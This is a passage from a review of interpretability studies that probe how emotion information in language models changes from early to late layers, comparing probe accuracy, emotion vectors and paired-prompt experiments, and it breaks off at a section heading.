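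Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, used the same collection of vignettes with its full list of 13 emotions. They wrote a prompt that should be completed with the name of the emotion, and trained linear probes on its last token in ten models from five families. Accuracy levelled off by layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B, and also around the middle in the other nine models. This closely matches Maheswaran and Desarkar's results for Llama 3.2 1B, where accuracy on the vignettes, with solved examples in the prompt, reached 0.78 at layer 9 and then gained only two more points.

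Two further studies used measures other than accuracy on a list of emotions. Choi and Weber averaged the accuracy of probes that each separate two emotions. Van der Ben and colleagues correlated the main direction of variation among 171 emotion vectors with human ratings of valence, without training a probe. The table orders the results by the relative depth at which each measure is highest.

| Model and study | Texts and position | Highest value | Where | Rest of the curve |
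|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Maheswaran and Desarkar | Tweets without an instruction, last token | 0.57 (six classes) | Layers 4–8 of 32 (13–25%) | Falls to 0.51, ends at 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, van der Ben and colleagues | Stories by Gemma, average over tokens | 0.83 (correlation with valence) | Layer 16 of 42 (38%) | 0.14 one layer later |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Bollepally and colleagues | Situation descriptions, average over tokens | 0.64 (ten classes) | Layer 11 of 28 (39%) | Similar over layers 8–17, then declines |
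| Gemma-2-9B, Choi and Weber | Reddit comments, average over tokens | Above 0.9 (pairs) | Layer 20 of 42 (48%) | Above 0.9 at every layer |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B, Zhang and Zhong | Reddit-style texts, last token | 0.78 (seven classes) | Layer 14 of 28 (50%) | 0.77 at 75 and 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Maheswaran and Desarkar | Vignettes with a question, last token | 0.81 (six classes) | From layer 16 of 32 (50%) | 0.79–0.81 to the end |
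| Llama 3.2 1B, Tak and colleagues | Vignettes with a prompt for the emotion, last token | Shown only as a chart (13 classes) | Layer 10 of 16 (63%) | Level to the end |
| Apertus-8B, van der Ben and colleagues | Stories by Apertus, average over tokens | 0.72 (correlation with valence) | Layer 23 of 32 (72%) | Near zero until layer 17, 0.59 at layer 31 |
| Qwen3-4B, Zhang and Zhong | Reddit-style texts, last token | 0.80 (seven classes) | Layer 27 of 36 (75%) | 0.79 at 100% |
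| Mistral-7B, Choi and Weber | Reddit comments, average over tokens | About 0.89 (pairs) | Layer 27 of 32 (84%) | Starts near 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Maheswaran and Desarkar | Tweets with a question, last token | 0.81 (six classes) | Layers 26–28 of 32 (81–88%) | Ends at 0.79 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Maheswaran and Desarkar | Tweets without an instruction, last token | 0.57 (six classes) | Layer 42 of 42 (100%) | 0.42–0.52 until layer 39 |

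Maheswaran and Desarkar number their layers from 0, and the table counts the first layer as 1.

### Prompts and token positions

The rows for Llama-3.1-8B show how much the prompt can matter. The model, the tweets and the type of probe are the same, yet the best layers move from the first quarter of the network to the last. Maheswaran and Desarkar use this to explain a disagreement in the literature. They report that a 2025 study by Di Palma and colleagues, which used no instruction, found emotion in the early layers, while Tak and colleagues, who prompted for the emotion, found it in the middle. (Bollepally and colleagues cite the same study by Di Palma as support for the middle layers, so "early" and "middle" are fairly loose terms here.)

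Their explanation is that a model asked to name the emotion has to keep that information until the last layer, because its next word depends on it. When the model isn't asked, later layers can replace the information with whatever helps predict the next word.

This is plausible, but one of Maheswaran and Desarkar's checks complicates it. To test whether prompt length matters, they wrote a longer instruction that also asks for the emotion. With it, accuracy on the tweets in Llama-3.2-3B peaked at 0.58 and ended at 0.53, almost the same curve as with no instruction. They conclude that extra length lowers accuracy, but the prompt with solved examples is within a token of the same length and did nearly as well as the short question. If asking for the emotion were enough to keep the information in the late layers, the longer instruction should have kept it there too.

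A more likely cause is the token at which the activations are read. The prompt with solved examples ends in "Answer:", so its last token is always a colon, while the text with no instruction ends in its own last word or punctuation mark. The scores already differ at the first attention step in Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of short scenarios generated by a language model, a probe on that step's output scored 0.18 with both the "Answer:" prompt and the short question, where chance is about 0.17. It scored 0.52 with no instruction and 0.45 with the longer instruction.

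Judging from the scores, the short question also seems to have ended in a fixed token. The printed prompt ends with the text, but some marker or cue may have followed it when the researchers ran it. If so, the late peak comes at least partly from reading a token where the model is about to answer, and a comparison of instructions alone would need to keep that token the same.

The position each sweep reads from accounts for most of the differences in the table. Accuracy stays high to the final layer when Tak and colleagues read a token just before the answer, and when Zhang and Zhong read one that probably comes just before the model's reply. It falls in the later layers when Bollepally and colleagues average over the text, and when Maheswaran and Desarkar read the last token of a bare tweet in a Llama model. Gemma-2-9B is an exception, because its accuracy on bare tweets stays close to 0.5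 through most of the network and then rises over the last four layers. Gemma-2-2B shows the same pattern, and Maheswaran and Desarkar give no specific explanation for it.

Probe performance at the last token may also start to rise later, because attention first has to bring the information there. In Llama 3.2 1B, Tak and colleagues found that the last token attended mostly to tokens that matter for syntax in the early layers, and first attended to emotionally important words in the vignette at layer 9. Their probe's performance levelled off one layer later. They also probed each of the last five tokens separately and found a stronger signal in tokens closer to the end.

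A high score at the last layer in Tak and colleagues' sweep follows from how they selected texts. They kept only vignettes for which the model's answer matched the writer's own label, at least 2,700 of the 6,800 for each model. The model's answer is the emotion word with the highest output score, and the output scores are weighted sums of the last activation, apart from a rescaling that does not change their order. The model's output weights therefore provide a linear probe that classifies all of these texts correctly. Their informative result is that a probe does about as well at layer 10, with six layers remaining.

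### What the texts change

Probes reach high accuracy at much earlier layers on clear texts than on ambiguous ones. The generated scenarios are written in the second person and aim to evoke one emotion strongly. In Llama-3.1-8B without an instruction, probes classified 89% of the scenarios correctly at layer 4 and 97% at layer 14, compared with 65% and 70% of the vignettes. For the scenarios, including the question about the emotion made almost no difference to accuracy at the end of the network (94% with it and 95% without).

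Maheswaran and Desarkar also tested a version of the vignettes with the explicit emotion words masked. With the short question, decoding accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B still levelled off at layer 16, but at 0.72 instead of 0.81. This is decent evidence that the middle-layer rise reflects more than the detection of words like "sad", although other words that hint at the emotion remain in the masked texts.

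The results on dialogues need more caution. In Gemma-2-9B, probes classified the emotion in short conversations perfectly from layer 4 onwards under all four prompts, and in Llama-3.1-8B from layer 20 at the latest. Probes on the smaller models never exceeded about 75% accuracy. Maheswaran and Desarkar suggest that tracking several people's states takes a larger model. But perfect six-way accuracy on human conversations is hard to believe, since people often disagree about such labels. On the same texts, a simpler method picked out the more surprised of two examples only 70.5% of the time, even at Llama-3.1-8B's best layer. The perfect scores seem more likely to come from overlap between the training and test conversations, though Maheswaran and Desarkar do not report checking for it.

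### The chance score at layer 0

Zhang and Zhong also probed the embeddings (layer 0) as a baseline. Accuracy was 0.1432 for Qwen3-4B and 0.1436 for LLaMA 3.2-3B, close to one in seven (0.1429). They treat this as expected for a layer without context. Words can still carry information about emotion without context, since Bollepally and colleagues reached 54.5% with ten emotions using only the averaged embeddings of LLaMA's tokens.

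The two results are compatible if Zhang and Zhong's probe received the same vector for every text at layer 0. They used the last non-padding token of the input. In the chat format, the input ends with fixed markers that show where the model's reply begins. At layer 0, a marker's vector is its entry in the embedding table, which is the same whether the message is furious or joyful. A probe that always receives the same vector always predicts the same class. Zhang and Zhong's test set has equally many texts in each of seven classes, so that prediction would be correct for one text in seven.

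The final-layer accuracies suggest that the layer sweep used the chat format, although the paper does not state the format outright. For Qwen3-4B, the sweep's final-layer accuracy was 0.7877, compared with 0.7868 for an earlier probe trained on the chat format and 0.7512 for one trained on raw text. For LLaMA 3.2-3B, the corresponding figures were 0.7674, 0.7668 and 0.7145. Both sweep scores are within a tenth of a percentage point of the chat-format results and several points above the raw-text results.

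On a perfectly balanced test set, a classifier that always gave the same answer would score exactly 0.1429. The two reported scores are slightly higher, by the equivalent of about 7 and 16 more correct texts out of some 21,000. Slightly unequal class sizes, or averaging the accuracy over batches, would be enough to cause this.

Maheswaran and Desarkar measured accuracy at a fixed token after attention had run. With the prompt that ends in "Answer:", accuracy on the generated scenarios rose from 0.25 after one layer of Llama-3.1-8B to 0.75 after four. So the steep climb in Zhang and Zhong's curves, from chance at layer 0 to 0.74 at layer 7 in LLaMA, probably shows attention carrying information to the marker. Measuring how much of that information the model had to compute, and how much was already in the individual words, would require a different baseline, such as the same probe applied to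 the averaged embeddings of the user's own words in the same texts.

### Accuracy on one set of texts

Accuracy within one dataset depends heavily on which emotions the probe has to tell apart. Bollepally and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of their 45 pairs of emotions at layer 11 of Llama-3.2-3B. The probe separated "lonely" from "furious" with 98.8% accuracy, but "afraid" from "terrified" with only 60.3%, slightly worse than a classifier using word counts. Near-synonyms like these limit the overall accuracy of 63.6%, so that figure doesn't show that Llama represents emotion less clearly than the models with scores of 0.8.

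The same effect explains why results for Gemma-2-9B differ so much between two studies. Choi and Weber's probes exceeded 0.9 on average at every layer, including the first. Without an instruction, Maheswaran and Desarkar's scored 0.42 on the vignettes at the first layer and never more than 0.72. Choi and Weber's probes had an easier task (two emotions, and only comments that the model had classified correctly) and could use every token. Their scores began above 0.9 and had little room to rise, so their peak at layer 20 is weak evidence of where the model processes emotion.

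In Mistral-7B, by contrast, Choi and Weber's probes began at about 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and they conclude that the early layers do not encode any coherent emotional structure. This is surprising, because even word counts should separate joy from anger fairly well. The averaged activations cover the whole prompt, including a long list of possible answers in random order, which may have obscured a short comment. If the early activations are also small, the penalty on the probe's weights could have prevented it from using them. A word-count baseline on the same pairs would show whether the information was absent.

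### Transfer between sets of texts

A probe can do well on one set of texts by learning features peculiar to those texts, so Maheswaran and Desarkar tested whether a direction from one dataset works on another. For each emotion, they paired texts that express it with texts that express another emotion, and subtracted one text's last-token activation from the other's. They used the main direction of variation among these differences as the emotion's direction. They then tested it on new pairs, counting an answer as correct if the activation for the text with the emotion lay further along the direction, so guessing would score 0.5.

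Directions from the generated scenarios transferred very well. For fear in Llama-3.1-8B, they scored 0.95 on the vignettes, compared with 0.92 for directions from the vignettes themselves. For sadness, the scenario directions scored 0.935 and the vignette directions 0.965. On tweets, the scenario directions did better than directions from the tweets themselves for fear (0.775 against 0.725) and surprise (0.76 against 0.68).

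These comparisons are less surprising given that the two sets of directions differ in more than their source. The tweets' labels come from hashtags and are probably noisy, so a direction from clearer texts may be a better estimate. The researchers also picked the best layer separately for each score. However, the "own" directions had an advantage because the researchers made the test pairs by re-pairing texts from those directions' training data. The borrowed directions scored about the same without that advantage.

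The best layer for the borrowed directions was between 19 and 31 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and between 23 and 39 in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. In Gemma's early layers, directions for the same emotion from different datasets had low similarity and sometimes pointed opposite ways. Yet probes trained and tested on the generated scenarios were already 87% accurate at layer 6. So an early-layer probe can be accurate on one set of texts even if its direction doesn't work on others.

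In this sense, Maheswaran and Desarkar find a common emotion representation in the later layers, but what it represents is less clear. All these texts came with the same question, ending in "Answer:". Near the end of the network, the last token's representation has to contain whatever the model needs to output a word such as "anger". This would be similar for a tweet and a vignette even if the model had inferred the anger in different ways. Repeating the transfer test without the question would help distinguish a shared representation of the writer's emotion from preparation to output the same answer.

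### Alignment with human ratings of valence

Van der Ben and colleagues' measure can be low even where a probe would decode emotions well, because valence may not be the largest difference among the emotion vectors. In Gemma-4-E4B, using stories Gemma had written, the correlation rose unevenly from 0.40 at layer 1 to 0.83 at layer 16. It fell to 0.14 at layer 17 and did not exceed 0.22 in any later layer. With 171 emotions, a correlation must reach about 0.15 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level.

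Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model with 32 layers, has almost the reverse profile. With its own stories, the correlation stayed below 0.1 from layer 2 to layer 17, rose from 0.17 at layer 18 to 0.62 at layer 20, and peaked at 0.72 at layer 23. With Gemma's stories, it rose slightly later and stayed between 0.72 and 0.76 from layer 22 to layer 31. In the early layers, the correlation with Gemma's stories stayed between 0.089 and 0.091 from layer 2 to layer 10, which suggests that one large difference among the vectors, unrelated to valence, persists through these layers. Valence could still be present as a smaller difference, though Van der Ben and colleagues describe it as absent from the model's early layers.

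The choice of stories can matter as much as the choice of layer. At layer 12 of Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation was 0.77 with Gemma's stories and 0.06 with Apertus's. At layer 13, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.79. Van der Ben and colleagues had only nine stories per emotion in each set, compared with 1,200 in the original study of Claude, so some of these jumps may be noise in the vectors. Small changes can also swap the order of two directions with similar amounts of variation, so that the direction ranked first tracks something else.

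The results for arousal, which use the second direction of variation, are weaker. With stories written by Apertus, the correlation never exceeded 0.21 in either model. With Gemma's stories, it reached 0.45 at layer 26 of Apertus-8B and 0.43 at layer 36 of Gemma-4-E4B. The Gemma-4-E4B curve is very jagged, falling from 0.41 at layer 4 to 0.03 at layer 5. A change in the order of the directions is a more plausible explanation than the model computing arousal in four layers, losing it in the fifth and recovering it two layers later. These curves therefore do not show at which layer arousal is easiest to decode.

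Choi and Weber compared emotions with human ratings using a method that depends less on any single direction. They treated each pairwise probe's accuracy as the distance between its two emotions, drew a two-dimensional map from these distances, and rotated and scaled it to fit a map of human valence and arousal ratings. They then tested the fit against 2,000 shuffles of the emotion labels. It was better than chance at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B (including the last 14), and 34 of 80 in LLaMA-3-70B, mostly late ones. Only about one layer in twenty would pass this test by luck.

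In Gemma-2-9B, the match with human ratings extends through most of the network, while in Gemma-4-E4B the correlation disappears before the halfway point. These results come from different tests as well as different models. Choi and Weber's map can fit the ratings even if valence isn't the largest source of variation among the activations.

### Is there a peak in the middle layers?

In Zhang and Zhong's data, the accuracy of decoding emotion rises by over 60 points and then falls only slightly, although they conclude that the middle layers represent emotion most strongly. Accuracy drops by 0.8 points from layer 14 to the last layer in LLaMA 3.2-3B, and by 1.1 points from layer 27 to the last layer in Qwen3-4B. These declines are probably real, since the standard error of each score is around 0.3 points with about 21,000 test texts. At its halfway layer, Qwen3-4B is still eight points below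 its best score.

Most accuracy curves are better described as having a plateau than a peak. When Llama-3.1-8B was given the vignettes with a question about them, accuracy was between 0.79 and 0.81 at 17 consecutive layers. With 660 test texts, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the choice of a best layer would mostly reflect noise. Accuracy does often stop rising in the middle layers. The plateau begins at 29% of the depth in Bollepally and colleagues' results, and at 50 to 63% in those of Tak and colleagues and for Maheswaran and Desarkar's vignettes. It can begin earlier for very clear texts and later for tweets with a question.

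A model may still carry information about the emotion even when probe accuracy clearly declines after the plateau. For bare tweets in Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy of probes on the full activation fell from 0.57 in the early layers to 0.52 at layer 26. Maheswaran and Desarkar also trained probes on the output of each layer's attention step at the last token, before the model adds it to the rest of the vector, and the layer 26 probe scored 0.68. Attention was still bringing information about the emotion to that token, but the probe on the full activation could not use it well.

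The probe may partly explain the decline in later layers. Maheswaran and Desarkar used the same penalty on its weights at every layer, but activations usually grow larger with depth, so the penalty restrains the probe less in later layers and makes overfitting more likely. Bollepally and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each layer and still saw a decline, so a fixed penalty cannot explain every case. Tuning the penalty at each layer for the bare tweets would show how much of their early peak remains.

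## How does the representation change from early to late layers?

A probe can be equally accurate at two layers that carry different information. At an early layer it may detect that the user wrote the word "sad", while at a later layer it may detect that something bad has happened to the user. The word and the event usually occur together in ordinary texts, so we can't tell from accuracy on those texts which one the probe is detecting. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that differ in only a word or a digit, ran them through Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared how strongly an emotion vector was active at each layer and token.

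This design makes the results fairly easy to interpret. Attention runs only backwards, so every token before the changed word has the same activations in both runs. The tokens after it are also the same words and start from identical embeddings, so any difference there must have come through attention. Hollowell notes that the study does not disclose how many layers Claude has. The exact relative depths of "early" and "late" layers are therefore unknown, except that most of the study's analyses use a layer about two-thirds of the way through.

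### A marriage going "hard" or "good"

Two versions of a user's message differ only in whether the user says things have been "really hard" or "really good" lately. In both, the user has been married for ten years, the couple is throwing a big anniversary party with their closest friends and live music, and the user asks what to do.

At the word "hard" or "good", the activation of the "happy" vector differs most in the early layers, which respond to the tone of the word itself. In the sentence about the party, it differs in the late layers but hardly at all in the early ones. The small early difference is partly due to the experiment's design, because the embeddings are identical and an early layer has had few attention steps in which to change them. The late difference is more informative because it means that the late activations at a word like "throwing" depend on how the marriage is going.

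Sofroniew and colleagues call this late difference substantial, but it peaks at "throwing", before the user has mentioned the party, and is low for the rest of the sentence. Perhaps the cheerful words that follow outweigh the context. The difference is large again at the colon after "Assistant", where the "happy" vector is much more active in the "good" version. The model is probably preparing different replies, since a couple in trouble needs different advice about a party than a happy couple does.

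### 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol

Another user writes "I feel really great right now", says they have just taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and that all the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. The two versions differ by only one digit, which changes the dose from safe to life-threatening.

The early layers show no systematic difference at the digit, since "1" and "8" have no particular emotional tone. In later layers, the "terrified" vector becomes more active in the 8,000 mg version. The difference is sharpest at the Assistant colon, but it also appears on the user's words after the dose, where the user expresses only relief. The late-layer signal on these words is therefore an assessment of danger, not the user's expressed feeling. A monitor that used this vector to track users' fear would register fear in a person who reports feeling great.

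A single pair of digits is weak evidence, because "8,000" might raise the vector for reasons unrelated to medicine. In another test, Sofroniew and colleagues varied the dose in a plainer sentence about back pain and found that the activation of their emotion vectors at the colon after "Assistant" varied with it. The effect is therefore less likely to come from one particular digit. A useful control would be a quantity that is harmless at either size, such as 1,000 or 8,000 steps walked.

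"Terrified" also may not be the right name for what rises. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method behind the vectors cannot separate an emotion from the situations that usually come with it. Stories about terrified characters tend to put them in danger, so a direction averaged from such stories will contain danger as well as terror. The paper proposes that the model represents features of the situation, such as whether its consequences can be reversed, and that the emotion vectors capture these features only partly. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that their vectors may be partially confounded with the stories' settings.

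The Tylenol prompt somewhat supports this objection, because it describes a cheerful person in a dangerous situation and the vector follows the danger. But the vector could also reflect how a reader would feel on learning of the overdose, or the concern that the Assistant is about to express. Testing the opposite case, such as a user who is terrified of a harmless moth, would help distinguish between these explanations.

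### "Feeling" or "not feeling" an emotion

In the third experiment, the user says either that they are feeling a certain emotion or that they are not. At the emotion word, the vector for that emotion is about equally active in both versions in the early layers. By the late layers, it has dropped to near zero in the negated version but remains strongly positive in the other. At "now", the last word of the statement, the two versions already differ in the early layers, while at the Assistant colon they differ only in later layers.

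The negation is visible at an earlier layer at the later word "now" than at "sad", possibly because the residual stream at "sad" starts with the embedding of "sad", which dominates the first few layers regardless of what attention adds. The embedding of "now" has no strong emotional tone, so even a small contribution from attention is visible there. However, the early difference at "now" may come only from "not" having its own effect on the vector, before any layer has combined it with the emotion. Under either explanation, the statement in the study's figure caption that "negation is resolved in mid-to-late layers" holds for the emotion word but not for every token.

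Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found earlier evidence of this in much smaller models, such as GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, they looked for a single direction running from negative to positive sentiment, and tested 27 phrases containing a negation, such as "Don't doubt it". At layer 1, "doubt" was negative along this direction, but by layer 10 it was positive. Between 78% and 100% of the phrases flipped, depending on how they had found the direction.

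In Claude the negated emotion fell to about zero, whereas in GPT-2 the sentiment changed sign. This is probably because the directions represent different things. Sentiment has an opposite, so the negation of something bad is usually good. But someone who is not feeling sad may be happy, angry or just tired, so the sentence rules out only sadness.

### Two people with different emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions. A second statement mentions both people again. At the emotion words, the corresponding vectors are active from the early layers onwards. At a later mention, such as "her" for a friend described as calm, the "calm" vector's activation is low in the early layers and rises in the later ones. The activation for the other person's emotion stays low throughout.

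The word "her" is the same whoever it refers to, so the early layers have little information about which person is meant. To produce the result in the late layers, the model has to identify who "her" refers to and retrieve the emotion that the text attributed to that person. The marriage experiment doesn't show this, because its late layers could have carried over a general mood from the first sentence. If the model did only that with two people, both emotions would rise at "her".

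However, the model might match emotions to people by order alone. If the second statement always mentions the people in their original order, the model could assign the first emotion to the first person mentioned without having linked the two. Reversing the order in half of the scenarios would test this.

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that early layers encode the emotional tone of words and that later layers encode the emotion relevant to the upcoming text. They call the early-middle representations "sensory" and the middle-late ones "action". The four experiments fit this description well, but they used few prompts and only one closed model. On the user's tokens, it is also hard to distinguish an assessment of the situation from a prediction of what the user will write next.

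### Sentiment gathered at punctuation

The paired prompts show that information about emotion reaches later tokens, but not what path it takes. Three years earlier, Tigges and colleagues traced a path for sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models. They found that part of this path runs through commas, full stops and nouns with no emotional tone of their own.

In one experiment, GPT-2 small completed short film reviews that call the movie, for example, "incredible" or "horrible" and end with "This movie is". Nine attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention step, contribute most to the completion. Some of them write the sentiment of the adjective and the verb to the last "movie" token, which thus serves as a summary of the review. Others then read from the adjective, the verb and "movie" and write to the end of the text, where the model predicts the next word.

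The task for Pythia-2.8b, the largest model in the study, was much like the two-person scenarios. One character loves parties, another hates them, both receive an invitation, and the model has to predict how one of them feels. The important attention heads attended mainly to the comma after the statement about that character. They tended to write to the character's name where it appears again, and to the word "feels". A mechanism like this could produce the late rise at "her" in Claude, although nobody has traced it there.

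To measure how much the commas matter, Tigges and colleagues replaced activations with those from a version of the text in which the characters' preferences were swapped. They kept the attention pattern fixed so that the model could not compensate by attending to other tokens. Replacing the whole statement, comma included, reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 75%. Replacing only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%. Replacing only the comma, which summarises those words, reduced it almost as much, by 37%.

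The summaries also became more important as the researchers inserted more irrelevant sentences after the full stop that ended each statement. Replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the statements with nothing inserted, and 1.15 times the effect with 22 extra tokens.

Real film reviews gave a similar result. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing it only at commas reduced accuracy to 82%. Removing random directions made almost no difference. Replacing each comma's entire activation with the average comma activation lowered accuracy by 19 points, barely more than the 18 points lost by removing only the sentiment direction at commas, so sentiment seems to be most of what a comma contributes to this task.

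A probe may thus score low on an emotional word in a late layer even when the comma after it carries strong information. The same effect could explain a result from Hollowell's replication of the emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B. On natural documents, at least 52% of the vectors were most active at tokens with no conceptual content of their own. When a document contained the name of the emotion, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. Hollowell treats these peaks as a confound for interpreting a vector by the token where it is most active. Some of them could be summaries like those Tigges and colleagues found, but testing this would require removing the information at those tokens and checking whether the model's predictions change.

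### Texts without emotion words

Emotion vectors built from the training stories may partly detect vocabulary, even at a late layer, though the account of early and late layers assumes that they represent more than that. To prevent this, the prompt for the stories told Claude not to use the emotion word or its synonyms. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests whether that is enough, using new stories written by the same procedure for 12 emotions. It replaces the language model with static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context. A classifier trained on the average of these vectors over each story identified the right emotion for 41–51% of stories on new topics, compared with 8.3% for guessing. This result agrees with Hollowell's word counts.

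This weakens the evidence that the vectors generalise across stories, but it cannot explain the Tylenol result. A classifier that averages static word vectors would score the two doses almost the same, and would give the party sentence the same score after "hard" as after "good", so the change with depth in the paired prompts must come from the context.

In Gemma, the correlation between Hollowell's emotion vectors and human ratings rose more for arousal than for valence. From the embeddings to layer 31 of 46, it rose from 0.18 to 0.67 for arousal and from 0.48 to 0.72 for valence. This may be because individual words indicate fairly well whether a story is pleasant, while its intensity depends more on how the words combine. But Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because the match holds only in late layers and with all 171 emotions.

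Keeman's vignettes, which never name the emotion, allow a more direct test. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) extended the set from 96 to 192, covering eight emotions in six kinds of situation. Each vignette has a neutral counterpart of about the same length, with the same characters and objects. In one vignette, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund through six withdrawals. In the counterpart, the father looks at the same papers, but the fund has received six deposits and grown by 4%.

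A probe that separates these texts cannot be relying on emotion words, but it can still rely on words for events. Keeman applied VADER, a tool that scores texts using a fixed list of positive and negative words. It scored the vignettes as significantly more negative than their neutral counterparts, because of words such as "death" and "died". The reported test statistic implies that a random vignette scores as more negative than a random neutral text about 69% of the time. The scores did not reflect the intended emotions, since the typical score had the wrong sign for six of the eight. The vignettes for amazement, for example, scored as negative and those for grief as slightly positive.

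The vignettes need words for events, because a reader also relies on them to understand that the money is gone. But these words limit what a successful early-layer probe proves. The probe may have combined "zero", "balance" and "withdrawal" into a sign of trouble before the model has represented that a brother betrayed the father. Changing a few words and keeping the rest, as in the Tylenol prompt, is a stronger test of whether a layer represents the situation.

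### Does detecting emotion come before identifying it?

Keeman's *Whether, Not Which* uses the original 96 vignettes to argue that models process emotion in two ways. "Affect reception" detects that something emotionally significant is happening, and "emotion categorization" identifies the emotion. The distinction comes from neuroscience, where researchers have found that people respond to emotional significance before they recognise a specific emotion. Keeman presents this as an analogy and does not claim that layers correspond to parts of the brain.

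The evidence comes from probes on six models. The probes read each model's activations at the colon after "Answer" in a prompt that asks for the emotion. The table's scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Emotional or neutral, on vignettes: layer where the score reaches its ceiling | Which of eight emotions, on texts with emotion words: best layer | Which of eight emotions, on vignettes: best score |
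|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 6 of 16 | 12 | 0.954 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, chat | 4 of 16 | 11 | 0.933 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 4 of 32 | 18 | 0.988 |
| Llama-3-8B, chat | 3 of 32 | 32 | 0.981 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 5 of 42 | 33 | 0.989 |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat | 4 of 42 | 22 | 0.987 |

The best layer for identifying the emotion is always later than the layer where detection reaches its ceiling. Identification also declines more than detection when the text has no emotion words. On texts that contain emotion words, the eight-way score is at least 0.999 in every model. On the vignettes, which don't, it is about 5 to 7 points lower in the smallest models and 1 to 2 points lower in the others.

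These figures do not show that detection happens first, because they compare the layer where one curve stops rising with the layer where another is highest. As in the layer sweeps, the highest point of a nearly flat curve means little. For example, both versions of Llama-3-8B score 1.000 at their best layer for identifying emotions in texts with emotion words, but that layer is 18 in the base model and 32 in the chat model.

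Distinguishing eight emotions is also harder for any classifier than distinguishing emotional from neutral text, and Keeman had only 12 vignettes per emotion for training and testing. A layer could contain all the information needed for both tasks, and a classifier might still score perfectly on only one. Maheswaran and Desarkar's results suggest that the two processes at least overlap. Their probes already identified the emotion in most of the generated scenarios after four layers of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, about where Keeman's detection score reaches its ceiling. However, these scenarios are easier than Keeman's vignettes.

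A fairer comparison would give both tasks two classes and the same number of texts, for example grief against neutral in one task and grief against rage in the other. If scores reached a given level at an earlier layer for the first pair than for the second, and the same happened with other emotions, that would be good evidence for Keeman's order.

Keeman also offers causal evidence from activation patching, copying activations from a text with emotion words into the processing of a vignette. Keeman defines a patch as successful if it shifts the model's prediction towards the emotion of the source text. Patching succeeded in 75–87.5% of cases at the best layers when both texts had the same emotion, and in all 17 cases when the emotions differed. Keeman infers that the patch transfers only a general signal that the text is emotional, and that the model then identifies the vignette's emotion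 by itself. But if activations from a text about rage make the model more likely to answer "rage" for a vignette about grief, they transfer a specific emotion. The result would support Keeman's inference only if "success" here means that the model became better at recognising grief.

Removing parts of a model gives somewhat better evidence that identifying an emotion without emotion words takes more processing. In the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B, removing the attention step at layer 9 reduced accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on the vignettes. Removing a single attention step reduced accuracy by more than 20% for only one of the 16 steps on texts with emotion words, but for 12 of them on the vignettes. In the 8B and 9B models, at most one step had an effect that large on either kind of text. Part of the difference in the small model may arise because its answers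 on the vignettes are less certain, so any damage is more likely to change them.

In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study only how seven models identify emotions. Their prompt ends just before the model names the emotion, and they searched the last token for features that affect whether the model chooses a particular name. These features tend to appear in the middle or later layers, and the earliest ones have weak effects. In Gemma-2-9B, switching off the earliest features changed fewer than 20% of correct answers, while switching off those in the final layers changed around 80%.

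This is consistent with models identifying a specific emotion late, but we would also expect it if they identified the emotion early. When a researcher removes information from the last token at an early layer, attention in later layers can bring it back from the earlier text. Near the end of the network, few layers remain to restore it. Another possible reason is that Shu and colleagues measured effects on the name of the emotion, and the features nearest the output are the most likely to affect a word directly.

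The representation also varies by emotion. Shu and colleagues found that fear depends on a few features with strong effects, while disgust depends on a larger number of weak ones, which are often active together with features for anger. Different emotions may therefore become distinguishable at different depths, in which case a single layer for "emotion categorization" would be an average over them.

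Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, reports that good and bad news also take effect at different depths, with bad news earlier. The study used 100 sets of prompts, each with a good, a bad and a neutral version, such as being accepted into a PhD programme, being rejected from it, or just receiving an email about it. Venkatesh copied activations from the good or bad version into the neutral one, layer by layer, and measured the change in the model's next word. In three small chat models, the effect of bad news typically peaked at 14–27% of the depth and that of good news at 53–66%. Venkatesh suggests that a word like "rejected" is distinctive enough for a quick response, while a warm reply to good news requires more context.

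These depths are uncertain. Venkatesh does not specify which tokens receive the copied activations. If they all do, then replacing any layer makes the rest of the run identical to that of the good or bad prompt the activations came from, so no layer should stand out. The measure of negativity is also weak, because apart from "sorry" its words are neutral acknowledgements such as "okay" and "noted". Even if the result holds, it cannot apply to all bad news. No single word in the Tylenol prompt conveys the danger, and the "terrified" vector responds to it only in the later layers.

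## Whose state does a probe read, and does it last through the conversation?

In the Tylenol prompt, the "terrified" vector became active on the words of a user who reported feeling great, so an emotion vector need not match the mood of the person whose words the model is reading. In a conversation, the reply has an emotional tone too. If a user is frightened and the model is about to answer calmly, a probe that outputs "calm" just before the reply may describe the reply's tone rather than the user's mood. Sofroniew and colleagues tested for this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using messages whose emotion should differ from that of the reply.

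### The end of the user's message and the start of the reply

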